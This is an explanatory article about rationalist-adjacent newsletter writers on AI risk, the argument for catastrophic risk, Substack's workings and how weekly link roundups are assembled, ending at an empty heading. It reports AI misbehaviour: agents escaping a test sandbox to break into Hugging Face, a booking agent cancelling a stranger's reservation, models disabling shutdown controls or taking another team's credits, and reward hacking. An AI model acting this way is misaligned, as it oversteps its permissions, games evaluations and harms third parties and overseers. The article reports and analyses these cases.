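# Rationalist-adjacent newsletters and independent writers on AI risk, and their technology readers

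## Background: the AI risk argument, the rationalist blogs and Substack

Since about 2022, a small group of independent writers has brought arguments about the dangers of advanced AI to engineers, investors and policy staff. Most of them publish on Substack, a company that emails newsletters and manages their subscriptions. Many have ties to the rationalist community, a movement that grew from the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and focuses on sound reasoning and, from early on, the dangers of AI. The writers' central subject is the argument that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control, with catastrophic results up to extinction, though not all of them accept it.

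### The writers

Zvi Mowshowitz, once a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter mostly about developments in AI. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, writes Astral Codex Ten, the successor to his blog Slate Star Codex. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made his case about AI on the blog Cold Takes. Kelsey Piper explained AI risk to general readers at the news site Vox before joining The Argument, an online magazine. Jack Clark, a former technology reporter who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, writes the newsletter Import AI.

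Dwarkesh Patel publishes essays and a podcast of long interviews with AI researchers and company heads. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who co-founded the research organisation Rethink Priorities, writes about AI policy in The Power Law. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, writes Hyperdimensional. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a graduate degree in computer science, writes Understanding AI. Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer, whose staff report on the politics of AI.

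### The AI risk argument

The worry is older than any of these publications. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised it in the early decades of computing. In plain steps the modern argument runs:

1. Companies are building AI systems that plan and act on their own, and have strong reasons to make them more capable.
2. Developers cannot reliably give such a system the goals they intend, or check afterwards which goals it has.
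3. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and out of reach once someone switches the system off. A system with the wrong goal therefore has a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. A system more capable than people at planning, research and persuasion could prevail over their resistance.
5. People might never regain control.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) set out a more careful version of the argument in six premises. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplied them. A reader who finds every premise likely can therefore still doubt the conclusion, since six premises at 80% each yield about 26%. Carlsmith estimated a roughly 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, but he called this figure highly unstable and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

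Considerable laboratory evidence shows that setting an AI system's goals is difficult. In training, developers reward a system for some measurable proxy for what they want, and the system can score well on the proxy without doing what they want. The philosopher David Thorstad gives an example in his critique of the argument, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026): researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a well-chosen reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Checking a system's goals is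 no easier than setting them, because researchers often cannot trace why a model produced a given output, and recent models regularly identify prompts as tests.

Philosophers call the claim about resources and shutdown *instrumental convergence*. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of another. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) gave an early version of the idea, arguing that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change, unless their designers explicitly counteract this. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the best-known version in 2012. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The argument does not require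 malice or a fear of death. A program that schedules deliveries would have a reason to avoid shutdown because it cannot schedule them while it is off.

Thorstad grants that power is useful for many goals but disputes the inference from this to catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument has to establish the far stronger claim that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same objection to shutdown resistance, arguing that the step from a general reason for self-preservation to catastrophic resistance needs substantial extra premises.

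The objection is serious, and it makes the argument depend on how wrong the goals are likely to be. Thorstad expects the errors to be modest because language models understand ordinary morality. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer in conversation may be a poor guide to what it does during a task.

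In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven kinds of routine computing tasks. Each task had an official route and a shortcut, such as disabling the controls that were about to shut a machine down or taking credits from another team's budget. Most versions forbade the shortcut. Across all versions, the models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. The researchers deliberately kept the stakes low, so their result cannot settle whether any model would go as far as Thorstad's objection demands.

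In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A commentator in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) compared this to going to the teacher's house to steal the answer key. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander applied the steps of the AI risk argument to the episode as questions, including whether the system would have resisted being switched off if that would have prevented it from getting a good score. Alexander also cited the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as this one did, and a rogue AI that has left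 its servers and acts to evade human control.

Whether such a system could prevail is harder to test. A common analogy is to chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the analogy suggestive but sees many flaws in it, because chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled them, and because chimpanzees played no part in making humans, whereas people will shape the systems they build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a loss of control: sufficient capability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and a setting that gives the system access and permissions. Its judgement that agents could not yet operate autonomously for long periods dates from February 2026, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

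The claim that the harm would be permanent rests on the idea that a capable system with a goal of its own might work against every attempt to correct it. People could then lose the chance to learn from the mistake. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but is not *trying* to spread. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

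### From shared blogs to personal ones

Much of this argument was developed publicly on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. In November 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, began writing on Overcoming Bias alongside the economist Robin Hanson. His essays there, later known as the Sequences, dealt with probability, bias and how to change one's mind, and readers then applied these habits of thought to AI. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum where readers could post as well as comment, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Contributors to LessWrong gathered the pieces of the argument and gave them a shared vocabulary. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, for instance, builds on Omohundro's paper and refers readers to the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about a machine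 that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The entry also records exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Not all newcomers came because of AI; in a 2013 survey of 1,636 readers, a quarter had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought related ideas to a much larger public in 2014.

By then writers had begun to leave for their own blogs, in what members call the rationalist diaspora. Alexander, one of LessWrong's most popular contributors, launched Slate Star Codex in 2013 and drew much of the community's attention there. Mowshowitz, another contributor, also built up a personal blog. LessWrong continued, with new software in 2018 and a companion site for technical work, the AI Alignment Forum. On a personal blog, an author could mix AI with medicine or politics and write for people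 who had never read the Sequences. Ideas also spread through the press. Carlsmith's list of earlier discussions of the alignment problem includes a 2018 piece by Piper alongside technical papers. Alexander launched Astral Codex Ten on Substack in January 2021, well before ChatGPT made AI a general topic in late 2022.

### How Substack works

Chris Best, Hamish McKenzie and Jairaj Sethi founded Substack in 2017, modeling it on Stratechery, the analyst Ben Thompson's subscription newsletter about technology. Each post a writer publishes appears on a web page and goes by email to everyone on the list. Writers can make their posts free or reserve some or all of them for readers who pay by the month or year. Substack keeps 10% of that revenue, and the writer gets the rest, minus card fees. The company advertises that a few hundred subscribers at $5 a month "can replace a salary". That is generous,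 since 300 subscribers at that price bring in $1,350 a month after Substack's share and before card fees. A writer needs a few thousand subscribers, a higher price or a second source of income.

New readers come partly through recommendations, a feature Substack introduced in 2022. When someone subscribes to a newsletter, they see a screen of others that its writer endorses and can subscribe to those too (McKenzie and Monga, 2024, *Upgrading Substack's recommendation network*). The screen showed at most three newsletters until February 2024, when Substack removed the limit. Substack says the network brings in a large share of new subscriptions. The feature leads writers who already read one another to share readers as well, and McKenzie and Monga speak of writers curating their own "scenes".

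Comments also link the newsletters, in a less organised way. Under a post on Astral Codex Ten, one reader quoted a line about the Hugging Face incident, then added a favourite line from Mowshowitz, who had observed that the attack moved too fast for any human-driven response. Someone who knew only Alexander's newsletter would have come across Mowshowitz there without seeing a recommendation screen.

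Writers on Substack own their mailing lists. According to Substack's *How do I export my posts?*, writers can download a zip file of their posts, subscriber list and related statistics from the settings page, and a writer who leaves can load the addresses into a rival service. Followers gained through Notes, Substack's short-post feature, do not transfer. Ownership of the list is the main difference from a social network, where the company controls the connection between author and audience and can weaken it by changing what the feed displays.

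These arrangements favour writing that is long, frequent and unedited. Substack promotes its text editor as suitable for anything up to a 10,000-word essay, and no printed page or section editor limits the length. Subscribers pay for a period rather than for each article, so writers have little reason to split a long piece, and regular issues give subscribers a reason to renew. With no one to approve the text, a writer can respond to an announcement within hours, but the post may reach inboxes unchecked. Corrections tend to come later, from the comments, and readers who saw only the email may miss them.

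Newsletters are under some strain in late 2026. In *Why everyone in media is freaking out about Substack* (2026), Jeremiah Johnson relays press reports of slower subscriber growth and lower open rates (the share of emails that recipients open). In *Was 2026 'peak newsletter'?* (2026), Casey Newton points out that Substack has not updated its figure of 5 million paid subscriptions for a year and a half. Newton is hardly neutral, since he took his own newsletter, Platformer, off Substack in 2024 in a dispute over extremist content. But he also reports that the biggest newsletters earn as much as ever, while newcomers struggle to turn free readers into paying ones. Some readers have stopped opening newsletters. Peter Yang, who makes AI tutorials, told Newton's followers that he leaves news and tips to an AI agent and then asks it for details, a habit that threatens link digests more than essays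 people read for their author.

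## What makes a writer rationalist-adjacent

A rationalist-adjacent writer shares sources, methods or social ties with the rationalist community without necessarily belonging to it or accepting its views on AI. The label is loose, since some people adopt it after drifting away from the community and others apply it to economists or journalists who never joined. Asking writers how they see themselves doesn't help much, because the association can be awkward. Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, an essay on rationalist writing as a genre, says that even admitting to reading such work can feel like a social misstep in progressive circles. An outsider can more usefully check for four signs: common sources, common methods, mutual links and personal ties.

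### Four marks

The community formed around a body of texts. In *The Ideology Is Not The Movement* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Alexander recalled how people who liked Yudkowsky's Sequences met in the comments, then in person, and came to be called "rationalists". The essays' jargon spread with the group. Alexander's own archive has since gained a similar standing. In *Substack and Other Blog Recommendations*, Mowshowitz (2025) calls many of the old Slate Star Codex posts foundational. He adds that his newsletter would be a lot worse without LessWrong and Marginal Revolution, the blog of the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok.

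To show how sure they are, these writers attach probabilities to claims, open posts with a note on their "epistemic status" (how confident the author is in what follows), and publish predictions that they later score. If someone gives 70% to each of twenty predictions, about fourteen should come true; nineteen would suggest too much caution, and eight too much confidence. LessWrong's regular survey includes a calibration question of this kind, which the organiser changes every year, according to the *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments*. Matthew Yglesias, who writes about American politics in Slow Boring, also makes yearly predictions, and Mowshowitz calls Yglesias's approach "proto-rationalist". Bookmakers and weather forecasters have similar habits, though, so these methods alone are weak evidence that a writer is rationalist-adjacent.

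Links between newsletters are easier to trace. About half of Mowshowitz's subscribers came to him through other newsletters' recommendations, and his own recommendations have produced roughly one subscription elsewhere for every two subscribers he has. He had turned down every offer to trade recommendations, so one from him reflects his judgement of the newsletter, but it does not imply agreement. He reports profound disagreements with most of the writers on his list. The links are also not mainly about AI. Ten of the newsletters he recommended in 2025 dealt chiefly with other subjects, including construction, libertarian economics and British government.

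Personal ties range from close to slight. Alexander described the rationalists as people who befriend, work with and date one another. Sarah Constantin, who writes about science and technology in Rough Diamonds, is one of Mowshowitz's closest friends and once worked for him. Other writers are only acquaintances who met through an interview or at a conference.

A single mark is weak evidence that a writer is rationalist-adjacent. Yglesias pointed out in Slow Boring's *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics* (2021) that the columnists Ross Douthat and Ezra Klein read Slate Star Codex, but that hardly makes either of them rationalist-adjacent. Adjacency is a matter of degree, and the case for it grows with each additional mark.

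A writer can have all four and still reject the AI risk argument. Robin Hanson shared a blog with Yudkowsky in the community's earliest days. Mowshowitz recommends Hanson's writing but disagrees with him on every aspect of AI, including whether people should welcome being driven extinct by it. Alexander said explicitly that no belief qualifies or disqualifies a member.

Some readers doubt this. One complained under a later post of Alexander's that in practice a good rationalist also has to believe in AI risk, effective altruism and possibly cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Another replied that some of the harshest coherent arguments against all three had come from inside the community. The complaint has some merit, since Alexander's post itself recommended "various AI safety stuff" to readers looking for more serious work on rationality. Belief in AI risk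 is surely more common among these writers than among the public, but a writer can have the marks without it.

### Members, effective altruists, journalists and campaigners

People belong to the rationalist community through shared history and the company they keep. Alexander is a member, but in *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) he denied that this made his blog rationalist, just as a Christian's blog isn't necessarily a Christian blog. Only 13% of his commenters identified as rationalists in his survey, and almost none of the rationalists he knew in person commented. He compared the blog to a church picnic, which is open to anyone, rather than a monastery, which chooses its members and asks more of them.

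sapphire and other editors, in *List of Blogs*, a directory on the AI Alignment Forum, give adjacent blogs a heading of their own. Under it stand Marginal Revolution, the economics blogs Econlog and Noahpinion, and Shtetl-Optimized, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Mowshowitz appears elsewhere, under general rationality and philosophy. On this reading he and Alexander are members whose newsletters reach well beyond the community, while Cowen and Aaronson are adjacent in the strict sense. In everyday use, "rationalist-adjacent" covers both.

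Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to find out how to do the most good with money or a career, and asks its followers to act on the answer. It overlaps heavily with the rationalist community, but a writer can read the same work and have the same friends without making that commitment. Alexander said that his disclaimers about rationalism applied to effective altruism "100x more". Mowshowitz gets frustrated when Astral Codex Ten covers effective altruism.

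A technology journalist may read LessWrong as part of the job, as a political reporter reads party manifestos. Writing counts as journalism if it involves reporting, which means interviewing people, checking their claims and telling readers what happened. A journalist can also be rationalist-adjacent, as Piper was when she wrote for Vox and Alexander listed her among the writers he followed.

Campaigners differ from explainers in purpose because they want a particular result, but the distinction can be unclear, since an explainer may also call for a law. ControlAI, which campaigns for measures against extinction risk from AI, runs a newsletter that was among the ten outside Mowshowitz's own list that had sent him the most readers. He nonetheless describes it as advocacy rather than explanation.

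### The 2022 census

In June 2022, Grant Demaree informally counted how many rationalist-adjacent writers also saw AI as a major risk. Demaree (2022) noted in *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?*, a post on LessWrong, that AI risk hardly ever came up outside LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten. To check this impression, Demaree took Alexander's blogroll, his list of links to other blogs, as the standard list of adjacent writers and searched for each one's view of the statement "Misaligned AGI is among the most important existential risks to humanity." AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, and a misaligned system has goals its developers did not intend.

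| Stance in June 2022 | Number | Writers and blogs |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees and offers original analysis | 2 | Zvi Mowshowitz, Holden Karnofsky |
| Agrees | 4 | Jacob Falkovich, Kelsey Piper, Steve Hsu, Applied Divinity Studies |
| Ambivalent | 2 | Tyler Cowen, Julia Galef |
| No opinion found, to Demaree's surprise | 3 | Good Optics, Rohit Krishnan, Razib Khan |
| No opinion found, and AI is off their subject | 5 | Zeynep Tufekci, Derek Lowe, Slime Mold Time Mold, Freddie deBoer, Greg Cochran |
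| Partly disagrees | 3 | Scott Aaronson, Bayesian Investor, Dynomight |
| Disagrees | 2 | Nintil, The Scholar's Stage |

The groups add up to 21, but Demaree refers to 20 blogs, probably leaving out Karnofsky, who had just been set aside as an exception. Of Karnofsky's 88 posts on Cold Takes, 28 were mainly about AI risk, more than ten times anyone else's rate. The other five who agreed with the statement hardly wrote about AI risk, and those who mentioned it did so in one or two posts out of hundreds. Piper fits that description poorly, having explained AI risk to a general audience since at least 2018.

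Demaree offered eight possible explanations for the silence:

1. Some writers do not think AGI is a major threat in the near term.
2. The subject is unusually hard to think and write about.
3. The best writers feel they do not understand it deeply enough.
4. Demand is low, and LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Astral Codex Ten already meet it.
5. People engaged in the field are a challenging audience, and Yudkowsky might get angry.
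6. Writing about AGI for the general public looks weird, though less so since Piper and Klein had done it.
7. Some writers specialise in other things, such as mathematics or drug development.
8. A bad presentation might put readers off a better one later.

Demaree estimated that disagreement explained the silence of at least five of the 20 blogs, and perhaps nine, and that specialisation explained another five. He guessed that those who agreed but stayed quiet were deterred by a mixture of the subject's difficulty, lack of expertise, an intimidating audience and fear of doing harm. Cowen and Galef had both complained of the difficulty, and Galef said the abstract argument was too abstract to grasp, while any specific scenario felt too implausible.

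Commenters suggested other reasons. One quoted Yglesias, who did not write about out-of-control AI because the smart people who did had few "smart, tractable policy ideas" for dealing with it. Another objected to Demaree's advice that more popular writers take up the subject with an expert's help. The commenter replied that experts have little time to spare, whereas Karnofsky had talked to researchers for years as a funder of their work.

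Two of the bloggers responded with corrections. The blogger behind Applied Divinity Studies pointed out that Demaree had given the wrong name for the blog's writer. Demaree had also counted the blog among those who agreed, based on a statement that AI made up about half of all existential risk, but the blogger said that passage only used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates as an input. The blogger did think AI risk was important, but said they had nothing particularly smart to add.

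Nintil's author withdrew more. Demaree had counted him as a sceptic because he had endorsed the political blogger Curtis Yarvin's argument that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and that the world is too unpredictable for a superintelligence to master. He now called that endorsement too strong, because an AGI could still work faster and run many copies of itself at once. He compared it to all of Google working a hundred times faster without needing meetings. Nintil had been the only blog on the list to reject the risk recently and give a specific reason. The other blog in that group, The Scholar's Stage, had offered ridicule in a footnote, calling the appeals for donations to stop "Skynet" a grift. Its author acknowledged his own connections to rationalist blogging in *The Framers and the Framed*.

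The count is rough because it covers blogs that one man likes, and some of the quotations dated from 2017. Demaree classified Dynomight based on a passing remark about future jobs and admitted that the guess might be wrong. The broad finding is more reliable because it rests on how little the writers had published on AI risk, which a few misread opinions would not change.

### What the same writers did next

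Mowshowitz changed the most. On the day the census appeared, he answered Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone with a post that takes nearly an hour to read. By 2025, AI was taking time away from his reading on housing and energy, and he aimed to cover it so fully that his readers would need no other AI blog.

Within two months of its correction, Nintil published a long essay, *Set sail for fail?* (José Luis Ricón, 2022), which took up something close to Galef's difficulty. Ricón thought that writers on AI risk had said a great deal about why an AI might have the wrong goals but little about how it would defeat humanity, and that their scenarios put readers off with inventions such as overnight nanotechnology. He therefore assumed no advanced nanotechnology, no rapid self-redesign by AI and no superhuman manipulation. Even then, he argued, a hostile system with fast reactions,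 perfect memory and superior planning could be dangerous. He concluded that the risk deserved to be taken seriously and that every critique rejecting it outright was flawed. But he judged that developers could most likely enlarge the models of the day, such as GPT-3, safely, and that making society more resilient might be easier than aligning AI.

Dynomight gave a much clearer view in an October 2025 essay, complaining that people over-complicate the arguments for AI risk and asking readers how they would feel if aliens with an IQ of 300 arrived on Earth. In 2017 Aaronson was mildly in favour of superintelligence arriving sooner, given the autocrats then in power, but he began working on AI safety soon after the census. Cowen has also written more about AI, though in a direction that increasingly frustrates Mowshowitz. Falkovich moved away from the subject. In 2017 he called misaligned AI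 an existential threat and offered to match $5,000 of his readers' donations to prevent it, but by 2025 his newsletter, Second Person, was about dating.

Six of the 21 writers are too few for a second census, and the most visible changes are the easiest to find, but these cases do bear on the explanations for silence. Ricón said in 2022 that AGI still seemed some way off. After ChatGPT, that reason for silence became much weaker, as did the fear of looking weird. Specialisation and lack of interest remain, as Falkovich's case suggests.

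### Hard cases

Nate Silver, the statistician known for his election forecasts, is the easiest of the disputed writers to classify. He is rationalist-adjacent, even though he has a large audience of his own and doesn't need the community's approval. His models produce probabilities that anyone can score afterwards. Mowshowitz recommends his newsletter, Silver Bulletin. The two met when Silver interviewed Mowshowitz for the book *On the Edge*, and Mowshowitz found that they had very similar interests and ways of thinking.

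Cowen also counts as rationalist-adjacent, although he dismisses AI risk. His blog is one of the rationalist community's main sources, its members list it as adjacent, and he has supported Mowshowitz's work through links and his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. He departs from the pattern in his method. Mowshowitz observes that Cowen is guarded about his views and often makes declarations without explaining them. In 2022 Cowen wrote that rogue AI made his head hurt and that nuclear war was by far the greater danger. One of Demaree's commenters suspected that this was a polite way of saying the subject did not merit thought.

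Patel is hard to classify by his podcast because he interviews people who disagree with one another, and their opinions are poor evidence of his own. Mowshowitz highly recommends the podcast but in 2025 had not yet added Patel's newsletter to his formal recommendations. Patel's essays, where he puts dates on his own forecasts, are a better reason to count him as adjacent.

Clark's newsletter, Import AI, was on the same waiting list. His work at Anthropic raises a question about his independence, but co-founding a lab doesn't determine whether he shares the rationalist community's sources and friends. Import AI covers the community's favourite subject, but that isn't enough to make it adjacent, since many trade publications do the same. Clark counts as adjacent mainly because of links and professional contacts, so his case is weaker than Silver's.

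Lee is better described as a journalist than as a rationalist-adjacent writer. Mowshowitz thinks well of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, but having rationalist readers doesn't make Lee part of their circle. Their arguments do reach his audience through responses to the newsletter. When it published a post against the case for AI doom, a reader replied that current training methods control only a model's surface behaviour, and that uncertainty about the outcome was itself a reason for concern.

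Ball is the hardest writer to classify. In Hyperdimensional's *Let's talk about AI x-risk*, he responded directly to the community's arguments, objecting to stretched metaphors and nonsensical extrapolations and asking whether the superhuman persuasion that many worriers describe exists. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, written by a regular reader of his, describes him as one of the more thoughtful voices in AI policy but seriously wrong about whether a misaligned superintelligence could threaten humanity. Ball counts as adjacent because he knows the community's sources and argues with them in detail. In most other respects he is a policy analyst who came to the subject from policy work and is wary of regulation.

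## The weekly link roundup

A link roundup is a regular issue of links and excerpts with the writer's comments. The fullest example among these newsletters is Mowshowitz's numbered weekly "AI" series in Don't Worry About the Vase. Subscribers receive the AI risk argument in the same email as price cuts, court cases and jokes, so how much of the argument they take in depends on how he puts each issue together.

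### From Covid to AI #197

Mowshowitz wrote about Covid before he turned to AI. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from February 2024, he said he had switched about a year earlier and that AI now took up six or seven hours of his average day.

The series began in February 2023, after Microsoft added a chatbot known as Sydney to its search engine, Bing. Sydney threatened some users and told a New York Times reporter that it was in love. Mowshowitz's browser had filled up with tabs on the subject, so he gathered the examples, the press coverage and Microsoft's response in *AI #1*. He wanted people who did not know LessWrong to be able to follow the post. He left out most things older than a week, nearly everything technical and all speculation about how AGI might come about, though the series no longer keeps to these limits.

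Issue 197 came out on 3 December 2026, an average of almost exactly one issue a week for nearly four years. When he splits an issue in two, both parts share one number. The first issue ran to roughly 18,000 words, one from June 2026 to about 10,000, and one from August 2026 to about 15,000, so reading a whole issue takes between forty minutes and well over an hour. He usually publishes five posts a week, including the weekly issue.

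### How Mowshowitz makes an issue

He finds his material mainly on X. *Substack and Other Blog Recommendations* ranks Marginal Revolution second, after X. He also draws on LessWrong, where readers vote on posts. He advises others to read only recent posts there with a score of at least 200, plus those the site's editors pick. Much of the rest of his material comes from AI companies' announcements and reports. He pays for Bloomberg and a few other publications but avoids most paywalled sources because his readers could not follow the links. He is reluctant to listen to debates that have no transcript.

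He then sorts the items under standing headings. An issue opens with "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility", meaning everyday usefulness, and moves through new products, tests, fakes, jobs and investment to regulation. The arguments about catastrophe come late, and "The Lighter Side" ends the issue with jokes. Issues 172, 181, 193, 194 and 196 all share thirteen headings. Some take getting used to, such as "Rhetorical Innovation", which covers new ways of arguing about AI risk, and "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult", which covers technical safety. He adds headings when a subject grows. By November 2026 he had added "The Hackening", on a wave of break-ins, alongside the older "Cyber Lack of Security". Mowshowitz reminded readers in *AI #156 Part 2* that bold type in the table of contents marks his top picks and italics mark what they can safely skip.

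Within a section, the roundup alternates between excerpts and comment. In *AI #181*, Mowshowitz quoted a post by Andrew Curran about a man in Australia who asked his AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to book a popular gym class. The agent found a flaw that let it book weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. When the man asked whether it could move him up a waiting list, it cancelled the booking of the person in first place and could not restore it. Mowshowitz called this the best kind of misalignment incident because it was clear, harmless and very funny. He rejected Curran's suggestion that the agent was at least aligned with its user, writing that if he asked for a paperclip and the model murdered his neighbour to get one, he would have his paperclip and be very unhappy about it. He then told a second anecdote, about an office worker who lacked a password and watched YouTube instead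 of doing the task, and gave his view of what Claude should have told the man in Australia.

Mowshowitz said in *AI #157* that he quotes at length because no one ever clicks links, and that he meant to raise the chance of someone reading the whole passage from about 1% to about 25%. On his newsletter's information page, he says that he fixes typos, changes paragraph breaks and shortens passages in what he quotes, usually without marking the change, although an ellipsis shows a cut. He advises readers to check the original where it matters.

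Mowshowitz gives big subjects their own posts. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, *AI #172* covered the rest of that week's news, and a review of the model followed separately. Of twelve consecutive posts in his archive for April 2026, only two were weekly issues, while six examined two Anthropic models. Sometimes the weekly issue keeps a short section on a subject that has its own post. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) opens with three of these, each headed "Briefly on" and linking to the full post. When he has no time to separate topics, he splits the weekly issue in half, as he did after a holiday with *AI #132 Part 1*. He leaves other subjects for later, and in *AI #153* he listed those planned for the coming week and asked readers for reactions that he might work into the posts.

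The finished issue goes out by email, usually on a Thursday, and appears on Substack, Mowshowitz's older WordPress site and LessWrong. He starts correcting it immediately. He told LessWrong readers of the first issue that he was still editing it in response to late feedback and would import the new version when he finished. On his information page, he recommends the web version to anyone who wants the most accurate text and warns that he cannot fully check everything at the speed he works.

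More serious mistakes come up in later issues. Mowshowitz wrote about Patel's interview with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who replied that Mowshowitz had misinterpreted him too badly to be taken seriously. Mowshowitz passed this on to readers in *AI #136*. In *AI #170* he withdrew his reading of a text by the Pope. He had taken it as a call for laws, but now believed that the Pope was asking individuals to resist their incentives. Other roundups also contain errors. Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2026* (2026) opens with a standing notice that commenters typically find two or three wrong or misleading links in each monthly collection.

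### One issue in numbers

*AI #181* appeared on 13 August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The issue has 89 items under 30 headings, counting each development, document or remark and any replies to it as one item.

| Subject | Items | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 26 | 29% | OpenAI could not rule out that its new model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities |
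| Other alignment and safety | 12 | 13% | The gym booking |
| Uses, products, tests and forecasts | 22 | 25% | Two travellers whom Claude had sent to the same city's hostels |
| Business | 8 | 9% | Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public |
| Law, politics and society | 8 | 9% | A litigant in Connecticut who hid instructions to an AI in a court filing |
| Community notices, ways of talking about AI, jokes | 13 | 15% | A scale of how seriously people take AI |

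An item counts as "catastrophic risk" if it, or his comment on it, concerns AI escaping human control, mass harm, or efforts to prevent either. Some cases are debatable, and another reader's totals could differ by several items. The timing probably raised the share, since many of the 26 concern the break-in and the reactions to it.

Mowshowitz devotes his opening paragraphs to Hugging Face, but only one of the next 26 items, the gym booking, is mainly about safety. The discussion of catastrophic risk begins in the eighth section, his reply to an open letter by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and takes up most of the second half. On his information page, he describes this order and says he hopes readers will stay for the part on risk. Someone who reads only the introduction and the practical news will learn that something alarming happened in July but miss most of his reasons for thinking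 that worse could follow.

Posts by individuals, mostly on X, supplied 32 of the items (36%), and announcements or statements by companies and their heads supplied 20 (22%). Six came from podcasts, blogs and older essays, five from research groups and think tanks, five from government and four from the press. He names no source for the remaining 17, so a reader has to follow the link, if there is one, to find out where the item came from. The issue therefore reflects what people who post about AI were discussing that week. It is a better guide to disputes among researchers, who often argue on X first, than to subjects that few of these posters follow, such as courts or hospitals.

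### Other designs

Clark's Import AI starts from research papers. Each item has a headline, a teasing subheading, a summary, a paragraph headed "Why this matters" and a link to the original. In *Import AI 473*, Clark reduced a long paper from the research organisation RAND to one main point, that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open because no one knows how the approach to superintelligence will go. In *Import AI 482*, he covered a Chinese benchmark for writing software that runs efficiently on Huawei's chips, along with drone detection and a national laboratory's science test.

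Clark also includes some essays and public statements, but he is far more selective than Mowshowitz. He expects readers to tolerate technical subjects, but he tells them why he thinks each one matters. His readers see much less of the debate a paper may set off among researchers than Mowshowitz's do. He also writes fiction. In *Import AI 458*, he replaced the usual items with a lecture he had given at Oxford and a short story imagining a good outcome from the "singularity", the point at which AI progress outruns human understanding. Such a story can help readers picture an unfamiliar future, but it isn't evidence that the future is likely.

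Transformer sends out a weekly briefing alongside reported articles. In a job advertisement, Transformer (2026) described a newsroom of four covering the "power and politics" of AI for people who make decisions about it. That focus leaves little room for coding tips or chatbots' conversational style. Its articles also take less effort to read. Mowshowitz wrote three long posts about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, while Transformer's reporter Celia Ford wrote an article about one apparent contradiction, that Anthropic had described the model as both its best aligned and probably its greatest alignment risk so far. She took the explanation from the model's 244-page system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's abilities, tests and faults: a skilled mountain guide is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous mountains.

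Wildeford's The Power Law is the closest in design to Mowshowitz's roundup. Mowshowitz says that Wildeford does a subset of the same work, finding, summarising and responding to the main news in a shorter, more digestible form, and that he often catches things Mowshowitz has missed. Readers of The Power Law miss the minor items and long quoted exchanges but save most of an hour.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern published a monthly newsletter of notes and links, without Mowshowitz's emphasis on the newest items. Waiting a month lets a writer drop stories that came to nothing, but it is too slow for readers who have to react to the news. By 2025 no issue had appeared for four years, but Mowshowitz was still saving the old ones for their links, which few people would do with a weekly list of product launches.

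### Arguments or news?

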